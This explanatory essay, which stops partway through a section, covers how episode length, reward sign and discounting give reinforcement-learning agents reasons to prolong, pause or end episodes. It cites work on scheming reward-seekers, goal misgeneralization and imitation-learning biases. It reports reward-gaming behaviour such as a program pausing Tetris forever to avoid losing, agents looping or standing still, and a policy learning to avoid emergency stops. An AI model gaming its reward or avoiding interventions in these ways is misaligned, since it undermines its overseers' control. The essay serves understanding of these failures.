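# Incentives of reward-seeking agents to prolong, pause or end episodes

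## What is an episode, and what would it mean to seek reward within one?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in some setting and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers use this method to train agents that play video games and control robots, and to make language models better at conversation and coding.

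Most of this training happens in episodes. An episode is one stretch of interaction, from a starting state to an end, over which reward is added up, such as a game of chess or one attempt at a maze. The length of an episode and the way it ends therefore affect how much reward an agent can collect. Trained agents have paused games they were about to lose, circled for points instead of finishing a race, and cut attempts short to avoid a penalty. Saying that such agents "want reward" can mean several different things, some much harder to establish than others.

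### The vocabulary, in one game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a small video game that is a good example. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed positive one for taking the coin.

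The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as a step to the right or a jump. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each possible action a probability in each state. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes the screen image as input, and training adjusts that network.

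What the training algorithm tries to increase is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces rewards more the later they arrive. The sum stops when the episode ends. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and researchers call such a learner myopic. With γ close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full.

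Cobbe and colleagues chose γ = 0.999 because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At the start of the level, a coin worth 10 has a discounted value of about 9.5 if it is taken on the 50th step and about 6.1 if it is taken on the 500th. With γ = 0.9, the coin at step 500 would have been worth practically nothing, and training would have had almost no signal on the longer levels.

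The *value* of a state is the average return the agent would get from there if it kept to its current policy. The value is near 10 when the character is one step from the coin, near 0 when it is about to land on an obstacle, and exactly 0 after the episode has ended. Many algorithms train a second component, the critic, to estimate these values while the policy (in this context, the actor) chooses the moves.

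### Who ends the episode

A level of CoinRun ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The step limit is fixed, but the agent's actions determine whether and when the character dies or reaches the coin. An agent can hasten or delay only an ending that depends on its actions, so an incentive to prolong or shorten an episode can take effect only through endings like these two.

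CoinRun-Platforms, a larger variant by the same authors, has several coins scattered over each level. Each coin brings a reward of 1, and collecting all of them brings 9 more. The level ends only when the agent has every coin, dies or runs out of time. An agent could keep the game going by leaving the last coin where it is, but it would gain nothing and forgo 10 points. In this case, though not always, the reward encourages the agent to finish when the designers intended.

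Practitioners distinguish two ways an episode can end. *Termination* is an end defined by the task, after which no further reward is possible. *Truncation* is a cutoff imposed from outside the task, such as a time limit, when the task could have continued. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the maintainers of a widely used toolkit for reinforcement-learning environments began to report the two separately. Older versions gave a single "done" signal, and most users treated every "done" alike, although the algorithm should still estimate the value of future reward from a truncated state.

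The distinction between termination and truncation is not always clear. If a time limit is part of the task itself, as in a game with rounds of fixed length, then running out of time counts as termination. If a robot crosses a boundary and the designer stops the run, the Farama Foundation counts that as truncation, because the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of what the robot is supposed to learn. So an agent can sometimes cause a truncation as well as a termination.

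Some tasks have no natural end. For example, when an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the designer can treat each attempt as an episode that ends when the pole falls, or treat the whole run, including the falls, as one continuous task with discounting. The physics is the same in both cases, so an episode is to a fair degree something the designer chooses. This raises the question of whether the training process matches that choice.

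### The episode as named and the episode as trained

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that the designer names and that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of consequences that affect the training updates.

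To illustrate the second idea, suppose a developer gives a model ten minutes to collect gold coins and rewards it according to how many it has at the end. An action in the first minute may lead to coins in the ninth minute and to more coins in the eleventh. Only the coins in the ninth minute affect how the algorithm updates the model, because nothing in the training process responds to coins collected after the ten minutes. A model that ignored everything after that point would get just as much reward, so the incentivized episode is ten minutes long. Carlsmith also gives an outer bound. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, since no update could have depended on anything later.

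None of this determines what the model ends up caring about. The model in the example might learn the goal "maximise gold coins over all time" and collect just as many coins in its ten minutes. A longer-term goal might even earn more reward. In Carlsmith's example, a company immediately rewards a model for actions that look good for long-term profit. With good enough oversight, the model that gets the most reward could be one that really does pursue long-term profit. Carlsmith still calls such a goal "beyond-episode", because the later profits themselves never feed into the updates. The word "incentivized" is a little misleading here, because it refers to the consequences that shape the updates, and the updates may well favour goals that extend beyond those consequences.

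What a designer calls an episode is often the same unit that training pushes the agent to optimize over. In CoinRun, for example, each episode uses a newly drawn level, and nothing the agent does in one level changes the next. But a designer can also choose the unit badly. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. On Carlsmith's understanding, it would be a mistake to call each predicted token an episode and conclude that training never pushes the model to look further ahead, because the standard architecture lets training favour computation at one token that helps with later ones.

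*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests experimentally whether an agent seeks reward only within its current episode. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, choosing at every step to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The discount factor γ is 0, so the algorithm counts only the present reward and each step is in effect its own episode. As expected, the agent learned to defect when trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which makes better-rewarded actions more likely.

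With Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three out of five runs, even though the algorithm did not look ahead. If the previous step were equally often a cooperation and a defection, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would favor defection. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −½. Those cases weigh more heavily in the estimates, so the two actions look about equally good and cooperation can persist.

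The researchers also got cooperation with population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the algorithm periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperate leave themselves better placed for later steps, so this selection can favour them even though each agent's own learning is myopic. Large populations often ended up cooperating. How far the training pressure reaches therefore depends on the details of the algorithm, not just on what the set-up calls an "episode", and it may take an experiment to find out.

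For language models, an episode may not correspond to a single transcript. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. Suppose a model writes some code and then reports on whether it cheated. If the developers score the report separately, the report is its own episode. If work in several transcripts contributes to one shared reward, all of that work belongs to a single episode.

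### Two kinds of reward-seeker

An *on-episode reward-seeker* is an agent that aims only at reward on the current episode. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* also aims at reward in other episodes. For example, its goal might be "maximise my reward over all time". "Episode" here means the incentivized episode. Carlsmith calls the first kind a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". He thinks people move too quickly from the first kind to the second, as if a model that wanted what training pushes it towards must want reward with no time limit.

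A simple choice would distinguish an on-episode reward-seeker from a beyond-episode one. Suppose that each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the agent that acts the next day. Suppose also that the incentivized episode is one day long and that the agent understands its situation. An on-episode reward-seeker takes the 1 point, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker that counts tomorrow's agent as itself gives away the 10. No such choice comes up in CoinRun, so the two would play it identically. This limits what ordinary game-playing can reveal about whether an agent seeks reward beyond the episode. Which kind of agent training tends to produce is a separate and disputed question.

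Definitions also differ on why the agent seeks reward. Carlsmith reserves the on-episode label for models that value reward for its own sake. OpenAI's alignment blog uses "reward-seeking" more broadly, for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value approval in itself, or may pursue it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Both usages require the agent to represent the thing that scores it and to act on that representation. A small network that maps screen pictures to jumps probably has no such representation, beyond whatever its critic has learned about which states tend to precede reward.

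Redwood Research adds a related but narrower type of agent, the *return-on-the-action seeker*, which cares only about the return that follows its current action. If all the reward comes at the end of the episode, without discounting, that return equals the reward for the whole episode, so this agent behaves exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker. The two can behave differently when rewards arrive during the episode or when developers give individual actions different scores.

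### A reward, a policy and an aim

People often conclude that a game-playing agent pauses in order to get reward when the evidence supports only the claims that the reward favours pausing or that the policy pauses.

A reward can favour a behaviour that no agent ever shows. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so. The incentive to cooperate was present in all their prisoner's dilemma runs, but the plain policy-gradient learner almost never acted on it. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, training stopped too soon, or it had bad luck.

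Inferring an aim from a policy is harder, and CoinRun is the best-known illustration. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Further experiments supported the view that the policy had learned "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The critic had learned something different, a proxy tied to location. The coin still had some effect, since the agents missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result.

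Throughout the original training, then, the reward favoured taking the coin and the policy took it, but the agent was not pursuing the coin, let alone reward. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys earned it nothing extra and collecting them lowered its discounted return. An agent that aimed at return would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

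Carlsmith makes the same point with the gold coins. A model trained to collect them might end up seeking gold coins, gold things in general, or reward. If coins are the only gold things in training, all of these models can score equally well there. In an environment full of easily reached gold cupcakes, the model that seeks gold in general would reveal itself by going for the cupcakes and getting less reward. Telling the coin-seeker from the reward-seeker requires a test where the model can get reward without collecting coins, for example by altering the record of how many it has collected. Carlsmith expects a model that cares about the reward process to exploit such an opportunity, and a model that only wants coins to ignore it.

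## How does episode length enter what an agent is trained to maximise?

The return adds up rewards until the episode ends. In an equivalent definition, the sum continues for ever, but the agent enters an *absorbing state* when the episode ends. The agent can never leave this state, and every action there brings a reward of zero, so nothing after the ending adds to the return.

Ending an episode amounts to receiving zero reward forever. This lowers the agent's return if the remaining rewards would have added up to more than zero, and raises it if they would have added up to less.

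### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds the same number c to every reward. An episode of T steps that used to return G now returns G + cT. On average over many episodes, and without discounting:

new expected return = old expected return + c × expected number of steps

If every episode lasts equally long whatever the agent does, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy doesn't change. If the agent's actions affect the length, a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones.

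An agent might have two ways of doing a task, one that collects 10 points in 10 steps and one that collects 8 points in 30 steps. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step brings both totals to 11, and any larger constant gives the slower way the higher total. In general, the longer policy overtakes the shorter one once the constant exceeds the difference in their original returns divided by the difference in their lengths, so a very small constant is enough when one policy can make the episode much longer than the other.

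*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an agent that receives −1 for every step until it escapes from a maze, which encourages it to escape quickly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that if the designer shifts such a reward to +1 per step, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The shift preserves the differences between rewards in the maze but changes how they compare with the zero reward that follows the end of the episode.

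This is also why multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless. It leaves zero rewards at zero and positive rewards positive. Adding a constant would also be harmless if the agent kept receiving it on every step in the absorbing state, but the usual definition of the return fixes the reward there at zero.

With discounting, the added constant is worth c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) over an episode of T steps. This total grows with T but levels off at c/(1 − γ), because later steps add less. Extra rewards for intermediate progress also need care at the end of an episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that potential-based shaping, a standard method for adding such rewards, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in episodic tasks only if the final potential is zero.

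### When leaving beats staying

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is for ever, at a reward of r per step, or leave at once through an exit worth P. With discounting, the value of staying is

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

and leaving is better whenever P is greater than that. With γ = 0.99 and r = −0.1, staying is worth −10, so the agent does better to take an exit that costs it 5. With r = +0.1, staying is worth +10, and a prize of 5 for finishing the task isn't enough to make finishing worthwhile.

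Gao (2021), in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, interprets the discount factor as the probability of reaching the next step. At γ = 0.99, the process has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. At −0.1 per step, staying returns −10, which is worse than exiting at −5. At γ = 0.9, staying would return only −1, and exiting would be a bad choice. The break-even point is γ = 0.98. The discount factor, which designers often choose to make learning stable, can therefore determine whether an agent should quit.

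Few agents face a choice between leaving now and staying for ever. If a time limit will end the episode in 50 steps anyway, staying at −0.1 per step gives a discounted return of about −3.95, which is better than the −5 for exiting. Leaving is better only if at least 69 steps remain. If the agent knows a route to a goal with a reward of 10, it should take the exit only if the goal is at least about 138 steps away. At the start of training, however, the agent knows no such route. It has received a small penalty at every step and never the goal reward, so quitting can look like the best option.

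### The same grid with different step rewards

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses a small gridworld to show how much the reward per step alone can affect an agent's behaviour. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one of the squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Reaching the top right corner ends the episode with a reward of +1, and reaching the square just below it ends the episode with −1. Each action has its intended effect with probability 0.8, and the agent slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Rewards are not discounted. The chapter keeps all of this fixed and varies only the reward for being in any other square.

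| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route to the +1 exit, with a little risk left |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, however long it takes |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

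Other step rewards produce five further policies. When the step penalty is harshest, the agent walks from the start along the bottom row and into the −1 exit. The good exit is worth 2 points more, but the extra steps to reach it would lose the agent more than 2 points on average.

When the reward per step is just below zero, the cautious policy has the agent in the square next to the −1 exit push repeatedly against the wall on the opposite side until it slips up or down. An observer who saw only this behaviour might well conclude that the agent was stuck or broken. Each push has a 20 percent chance of moving the agent, so the wait averages five steps and, at −0.02 per step, reduces the expected return by about 0.1. Moving straight up would be quicker, but it carries a 10 percent chance of slipping into the −1 exit, which reduces the expected return by about 0.2.

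Once the step reward is positive, the agent can collect an infinite total by never leaving, and any policy that avoids both exits is optimal. This sharp change at zero happens only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, staying forever at 0.005 per step is worth only 0.5, so an agent near the good exit should still take it. Staying becomes better only when the step reward exceeds about 0.01.

### An ideal agent that seeks or avoids death

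The dependence on the sign of the reward holds well beyond the gridworld. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove it for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but theorists use it to reason about very capable agents.

AIXI assigns probabilities to its possible next observations, and these may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9 after some action, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning only that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if it had that probability of permanently entering a state with zero reward. The agent doesn't need a concept of death for this, and its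 specification doesn't explicitly set the value of death to zero.

Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward can be negative, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when one is available. Certain death has a value of exactly 0, and the theorems assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. When rewards cannot be negative, that action's value must be positive, so the agent prefers it to death. When all rewards are negative, every action that does not bring certain death has a negative value, so the agent prefers death. Theorists usually let AIXI's rewards range from 0 to 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome, whereas a range from −1 to 0 would make it the best.

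These theorems assume that death is certain, that all rewards have the same sign, and that the agent has nothing left to learn. When rewards have mixed signs or death is only likely, the answer depends on the specific rewards and probabilities, as in the gridworld.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, and each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. It never sees evidence to the contrary, because that evidence would be its own death. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" shows that, in the long run, its estimate of the danger along the path it actually takes falls to zero, whatever the true danger is. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but only if it has never jumped. In ordinary training, by contrast, the algorithm restarts the agent after every fatal episode and keeps the data, so a policy can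 learn from thousands of its own deaths.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that seeks its own death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction would be hard.

### The same shift with ordinary algorithms

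The shift also affects real learning algorithms. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) trained agents to balance a double pendulum, where each episode ends in failure when the pendulum falls. The original reward is positive, up to 10 per step. In a second version, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward so that none was positive.

One of the algorithms, a variant of soft actor-critic, achieved a mean return of 8,662 with the positive rewards and 35.5 with the negative ones, both measured on the original scale. Each step earns up to 10 points on that scale, so 35.5 is about four steps of balancing. In a second simulator, the mean returns were 7,458 and 140.

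Another comparison suggests that the negative rewards did harm mainly when the algorithm combined them with a value of zero for falling, rather than by simply making the task harder to learn. Algorithms of this kind estimate the value of the next state at every step, but normally set it to zero when an episode ends. When Kobayashi switched this rule off in the first simulator, so that the algorithm used its own estimate even after a fall, the mean return with negative rewards was 6,443. With a deliberately low estimate after a fall, it was 8,132.

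A physical robot that had to hang from a bar and swing with all its joints in step behaved the same way. Every reward was negative, and an attempt ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When future reward after an ending was estimated as zero, as is usual, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible. It also kept failing when endings got no special treatment, because the reward didn't depend on the current and the robot had no reason to limit it. Only the deliberately low estimate produced the intended swinging, though Kobayashi ran just three trials of each method.

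Kobayashi says that such offsets should leave the optimal policy unchanged in theory, and attributes the failures to how algorithms handle endings. The claim about optimal policies is correct if the task has a fixed length or the offset continues after the ending. In the pendulum task, however, the algorithm counts the reward after a fall as zero, so the offset changes which policy is optimal. The agent that fell over immediately had therefore learned the task it was given.

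### When the reward itself is learned

In the cases so far, a person chose the rewards and could in principle check whether they were positive or negative. Many systems instead learn the reward from human data, and its sign may then be accidental.

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit the function to their answers. If the two clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted answers the same, so the data cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a closely related problem, in which whether ending the episode is desirable can depend on an arbitrary constant.

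Some designers deal with this by setting the sign of the rewards by hand. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, learned rewards for three tasks with a simulated aircraft. For the landing task, where ending the episode usually means success, they forced all rewards to be negative so that the agent had no reason to prolong the flight. This works if the designer knows in advance which endings are good.

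The best evidence on learned rewards comes from imitation learning, in which the designer supplies demonstrations by an expert and no reward at all. A popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's. For each move it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is high if the move resembles the expert's. The agent's reward is a function of D, and researchers have used several:

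- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative
- log D − log(1 − D), which is positive if D is above ½ and negative if it is below

These reward functions all increase with D, so they all favour moves that look like the expert's. They differ in where zero falls, which affects the value of ending the episode relative to continuing it. Rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to prolong the episode whatever the task (*survival bias*), while rewards that are always negative encourage it to end the episode (*termination bias*).

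*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of survival bias. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so the discriminator's output D is ½ and the positive reward is about 0.3. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is about 0.48. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so that move earns roughly nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, because the loop collects the reward for the first move twice.

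Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an agent without imitation. They fixed D at ½ for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from any expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for staying up, as in many walking tasks, so a bias towards long episodes is most of what a beginner needs. A researcher who saw only the score might have attributed it to imitation.

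*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for the two biases separately with a pair of three-state tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. The researchers trained three implementations of GAIL on demonstrations of the right behaviour. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right. The third succeeded only when leaving was right. A published comparison between GAIL and another method may therefore depend on which implementation the researchers used.

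### Correcting the bias

Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning the value of an episode's ending. They add the absorbing state to the data, with a marker that distinguishes it from ordinary states. The discriminator can then learn whether experts tend to end up there, and the agent receives a learned reward for the absorbing state instead of the automatic zero. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward, the agent failed completely without the correction, even with 600 demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them once the correction was added.

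In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) found that a single absorbing state works less well when an episode can end in several ways. They used five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. They measured performance as the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

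| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no imitation | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative ("neutral") | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

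Agents with always-positive rewards showed survival bias by keeping every episode going until the time limit. Jena and colleagues calculate that, with an idealised discriminator, looping yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and practical values are nearly always close to 1. By contrast, agents given only a constant penalty solved the Empty task perfectly without any demonstrations, because they could stop the penalty only by completing the task.

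In GoToDoor, agents trained with a learned reward for the absorbing state had a success rate of only 0.26, about what they would get by opening a door at random. This is probably because all endings lead to the same absorbing state. If experts always end up there, the discriminator assigns it a high reward, and the agent can collect that reward through any door. However, Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original and was slow to learn even where there was only one ending.

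Their preferred remedy is the neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D). An agent then gains nothing by looping, because the penalties for moves that differ from the expert's cancel the rewards for the others. In GoToDoor, the always-negative reward produced shorter episodes than the neutral one but also fewer successes, as expected under termination bias. The advantage is modest, though. Across the three tasks with bad endings, agents succeeded about 95 percent of the time with the neutral reward and about 87 percent with the negative one, and each figure rests on only nine trained agents, three per task.

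Neutral rewards may also not be neutral early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same formula as used in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. They report that agents then commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties. The proof by Jena and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it applies to an agent that can already follow the expert until the last step. Their experiments also left out tasks like Hopper, where the agent has to learn to keep going. A reward that can take either sign is an improvement once the agent is fairly good, but it doesn't remove the bias at the start of training.

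A more drastic remedy is to make every episode equally long. A constant added to the reward at each step then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so its sign no longer affects which policy is best. The maintainers of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, recommend this for all evaluations of learned rewards. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL or similar methods on variable-length episodes.

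The maintainers' main concern is that the end of an episode reveals information about the task. A CartPole episode ends when the agent fails to balance a pole, while a MountainCar episode ends when the agent succeeds in driving up a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether rewards are positive or negative. The maintainers say that learning a reward for the absorbing state doesn't help, because it only lets all algorithms exploit the same information equally well.

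Fixed lengths can also waste computation, because the agent may keep acting after the outcome is clear and its actions no longer matter. The maintainers also allow exceptions, such as a robot hand that must solve a Rubik's cube, where knowing that the robot should not fall over reveals very little about the task. If a designer converts a task to a fixed length, the agent needs a state to stay in after it finishes, and the reward for each step there must include the same constant as every other step. Otherwise the agent will again have an incentive to finish early or late.

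The problem still arises in newer methods. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a policy that learns from an expert who can press an emergency stop. The researchers first treated each stop as a true ending and set the additional reward for interventions to zero. The policy still learned to avoid stops above all else, because a stop cut off all the reward that would have followed, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers solved this by treating the stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm still counts the value of the next state.

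*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds the opposite bias in agents that learn to reach goals without a hand-written reward. These agents estimate how likely they are to reach various future states. If an episode can end in failure, some of the probability belongs to futures that never happen, like the missing probability in AIXI's predictions. The standard method ignores this missing share and so overestimates the value of risky behaviour. The researchers corrected the value estimates and the policy updates for the chance of survival, using only the signal that a failure had occurred. Their agents then survived more often and reached more goals.

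## Why do agents pause or stall?

An agent that receives no reward at each step can still have a reason to prolong an episode if it expects a loss at the end. The best-known example is a program that paused Tetris just before losing.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper appeared on 1 April at a joke conference, but the program and its results are real.

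The program first infers an objective from a short recording of a person playing. The console has only 2,048 bytes of memory, and games store values such as the score, the level and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy assumes that winning means some of these values go up, so the program looks for bytes that rise during the recording. It also looks for lists of bytes that rise when compared in order, with later bytes counting only if the earlier ones are equal. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the level number drops from 4 back to 1 when the player enters a new world, so the program has to compare worlds before levels. It collects many such lists and gives more weight to those that end the recording much higher than they began.

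The program then plays by searching ahead in an emulator, which imitates the console and can save and restore the exact state of a game. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, at 60 frames per second. Most are built from ten-frame snippets of the human's play. The program takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate move, tries each candidate followed by each of the futures, and checks the resulting memory. It commits to the candidate with the highest score and starts again. The score counts only futures in which the inferred objectives go up, so a disastrous future doesn't lower a candidate's score.

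The program stacked Tetris pieces as fast as it could, probably because each one brought a few points, and never completed a line. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused the game and never resumed it.

Murphy's program could pause Tetris only because the human player had pressed the start button to get through the menus, which put that button among the input snippets the program could use. Pausing then beat every other input because every future in which the piece fell ended the game, while pausing preserved the program's progress. Some memory values, such as the position in the music, also keep rising during a pause. Murphy suggests that this makes pausing look like modest progress in Bubble Bobble, and the same is probably true of Tetris, where the inferred objectives seem to include frame counters. During development, these counters sometimes led the program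 to consider only futures in which it pressed nothing, until Murphy limited how much weight a single snippet could gain.

In Bubble Bobble, the program used pauses more productively. On its last life, it paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, while it tried successive sets of possible futures. When it found a good one, it resumed the game and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that letting the program skip a turn might give it the same benefit without the start button.

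The program didn't always avoid losing. In Super Mario Bros., it once jumped into a pit that was easy to avoid. Murphy attributes this to the objective, which didn't include the number of lives and fell only slightly when Mario went back one screen. An agent has a reason to postpone a loss only if its objective accounts for the loss.

Murphy's program is a planner. Murphy did not train it with rewards, and it had no policy that improved over thousands of lost games. It adjusted how often it used each snippet depending on whether the inferred objectives seemed to be rising, but it paused Tetris because it had simulated what would happen otherwise. The case is good evidence that an objective can favour pausing, but we can infer little from it about how often reinforcement learning produces agents that pause.

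### The arithmetic of delay

A trained agent can face the same incentive. Suppose losing gives a reward of −100, every other step gives 0, and the agent can pause for any number of steps. A loss 50 steps away lowers the return by 100 × γ^50. Pausing for 500 steps changes this to 100 × γ^550.

| Discount factor γ | Loss 50 steps away | Loss 550 steps away | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
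| 0.99 | 60.5 | 0.4 | 60.1 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 57.7 | 37.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the pause removes nearly all of the loss. At γ = 0.9, the agent has almost no reason to react to a loss 50 steps away, but when the loss is 5 steps away, its discounted size is 59 and pausing becomes attractive. Such an agent would keep playing until just before the loss and then pause, much as Murphy's program did, though for a different reason.

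Without discounting, a loss counts in full whenever it comes, so delaying it helps only if the episode reaches a time limit first. If the episode stops at step 1,000, an agent that stays paused until then avoids the full loss of 100, provided the training algorithm assigns no value to anything after the cutoff.

If the outcome is uncertain, the agent should pause only when it expects to lose more than it wins by playing on. If it wins 100 with probability p and otherwise loses 100, playing on has a positive expected return when p is above ½, while pausing forever returns 0. In that case, discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, since each step of delay reduces the value of a win by 1 percent at γ = 0.99.

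The incentive to pause also depends on a penalty for losing. If a game only awards points and stops when the player loses, then losing and pausing forever both bring zero reward from that moment on, so the agent may as well collect a few more points before the end. An agent trained only on its Tetris score would therefore have no reason to pause.

A designer could discourage pausing by penalizing every step. By the same calculation as for staying or leaving, at γ = 0.99 the penalty must exceed 1 point per step to make an endless pause worse than a loss of 100.

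### Standing still for a survival bonus

Some agents stall because they are rewarded for each step an episode lasts. Hopper and similar walking tasks, for example, give a bonus for staying upright. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania and colleagues (2018) trained agents on these tasks by making random changes to a policy and moving it towards the changes that led to more reward. This often produced policies that made the robots stand still for all 1,000 steps of an episode.

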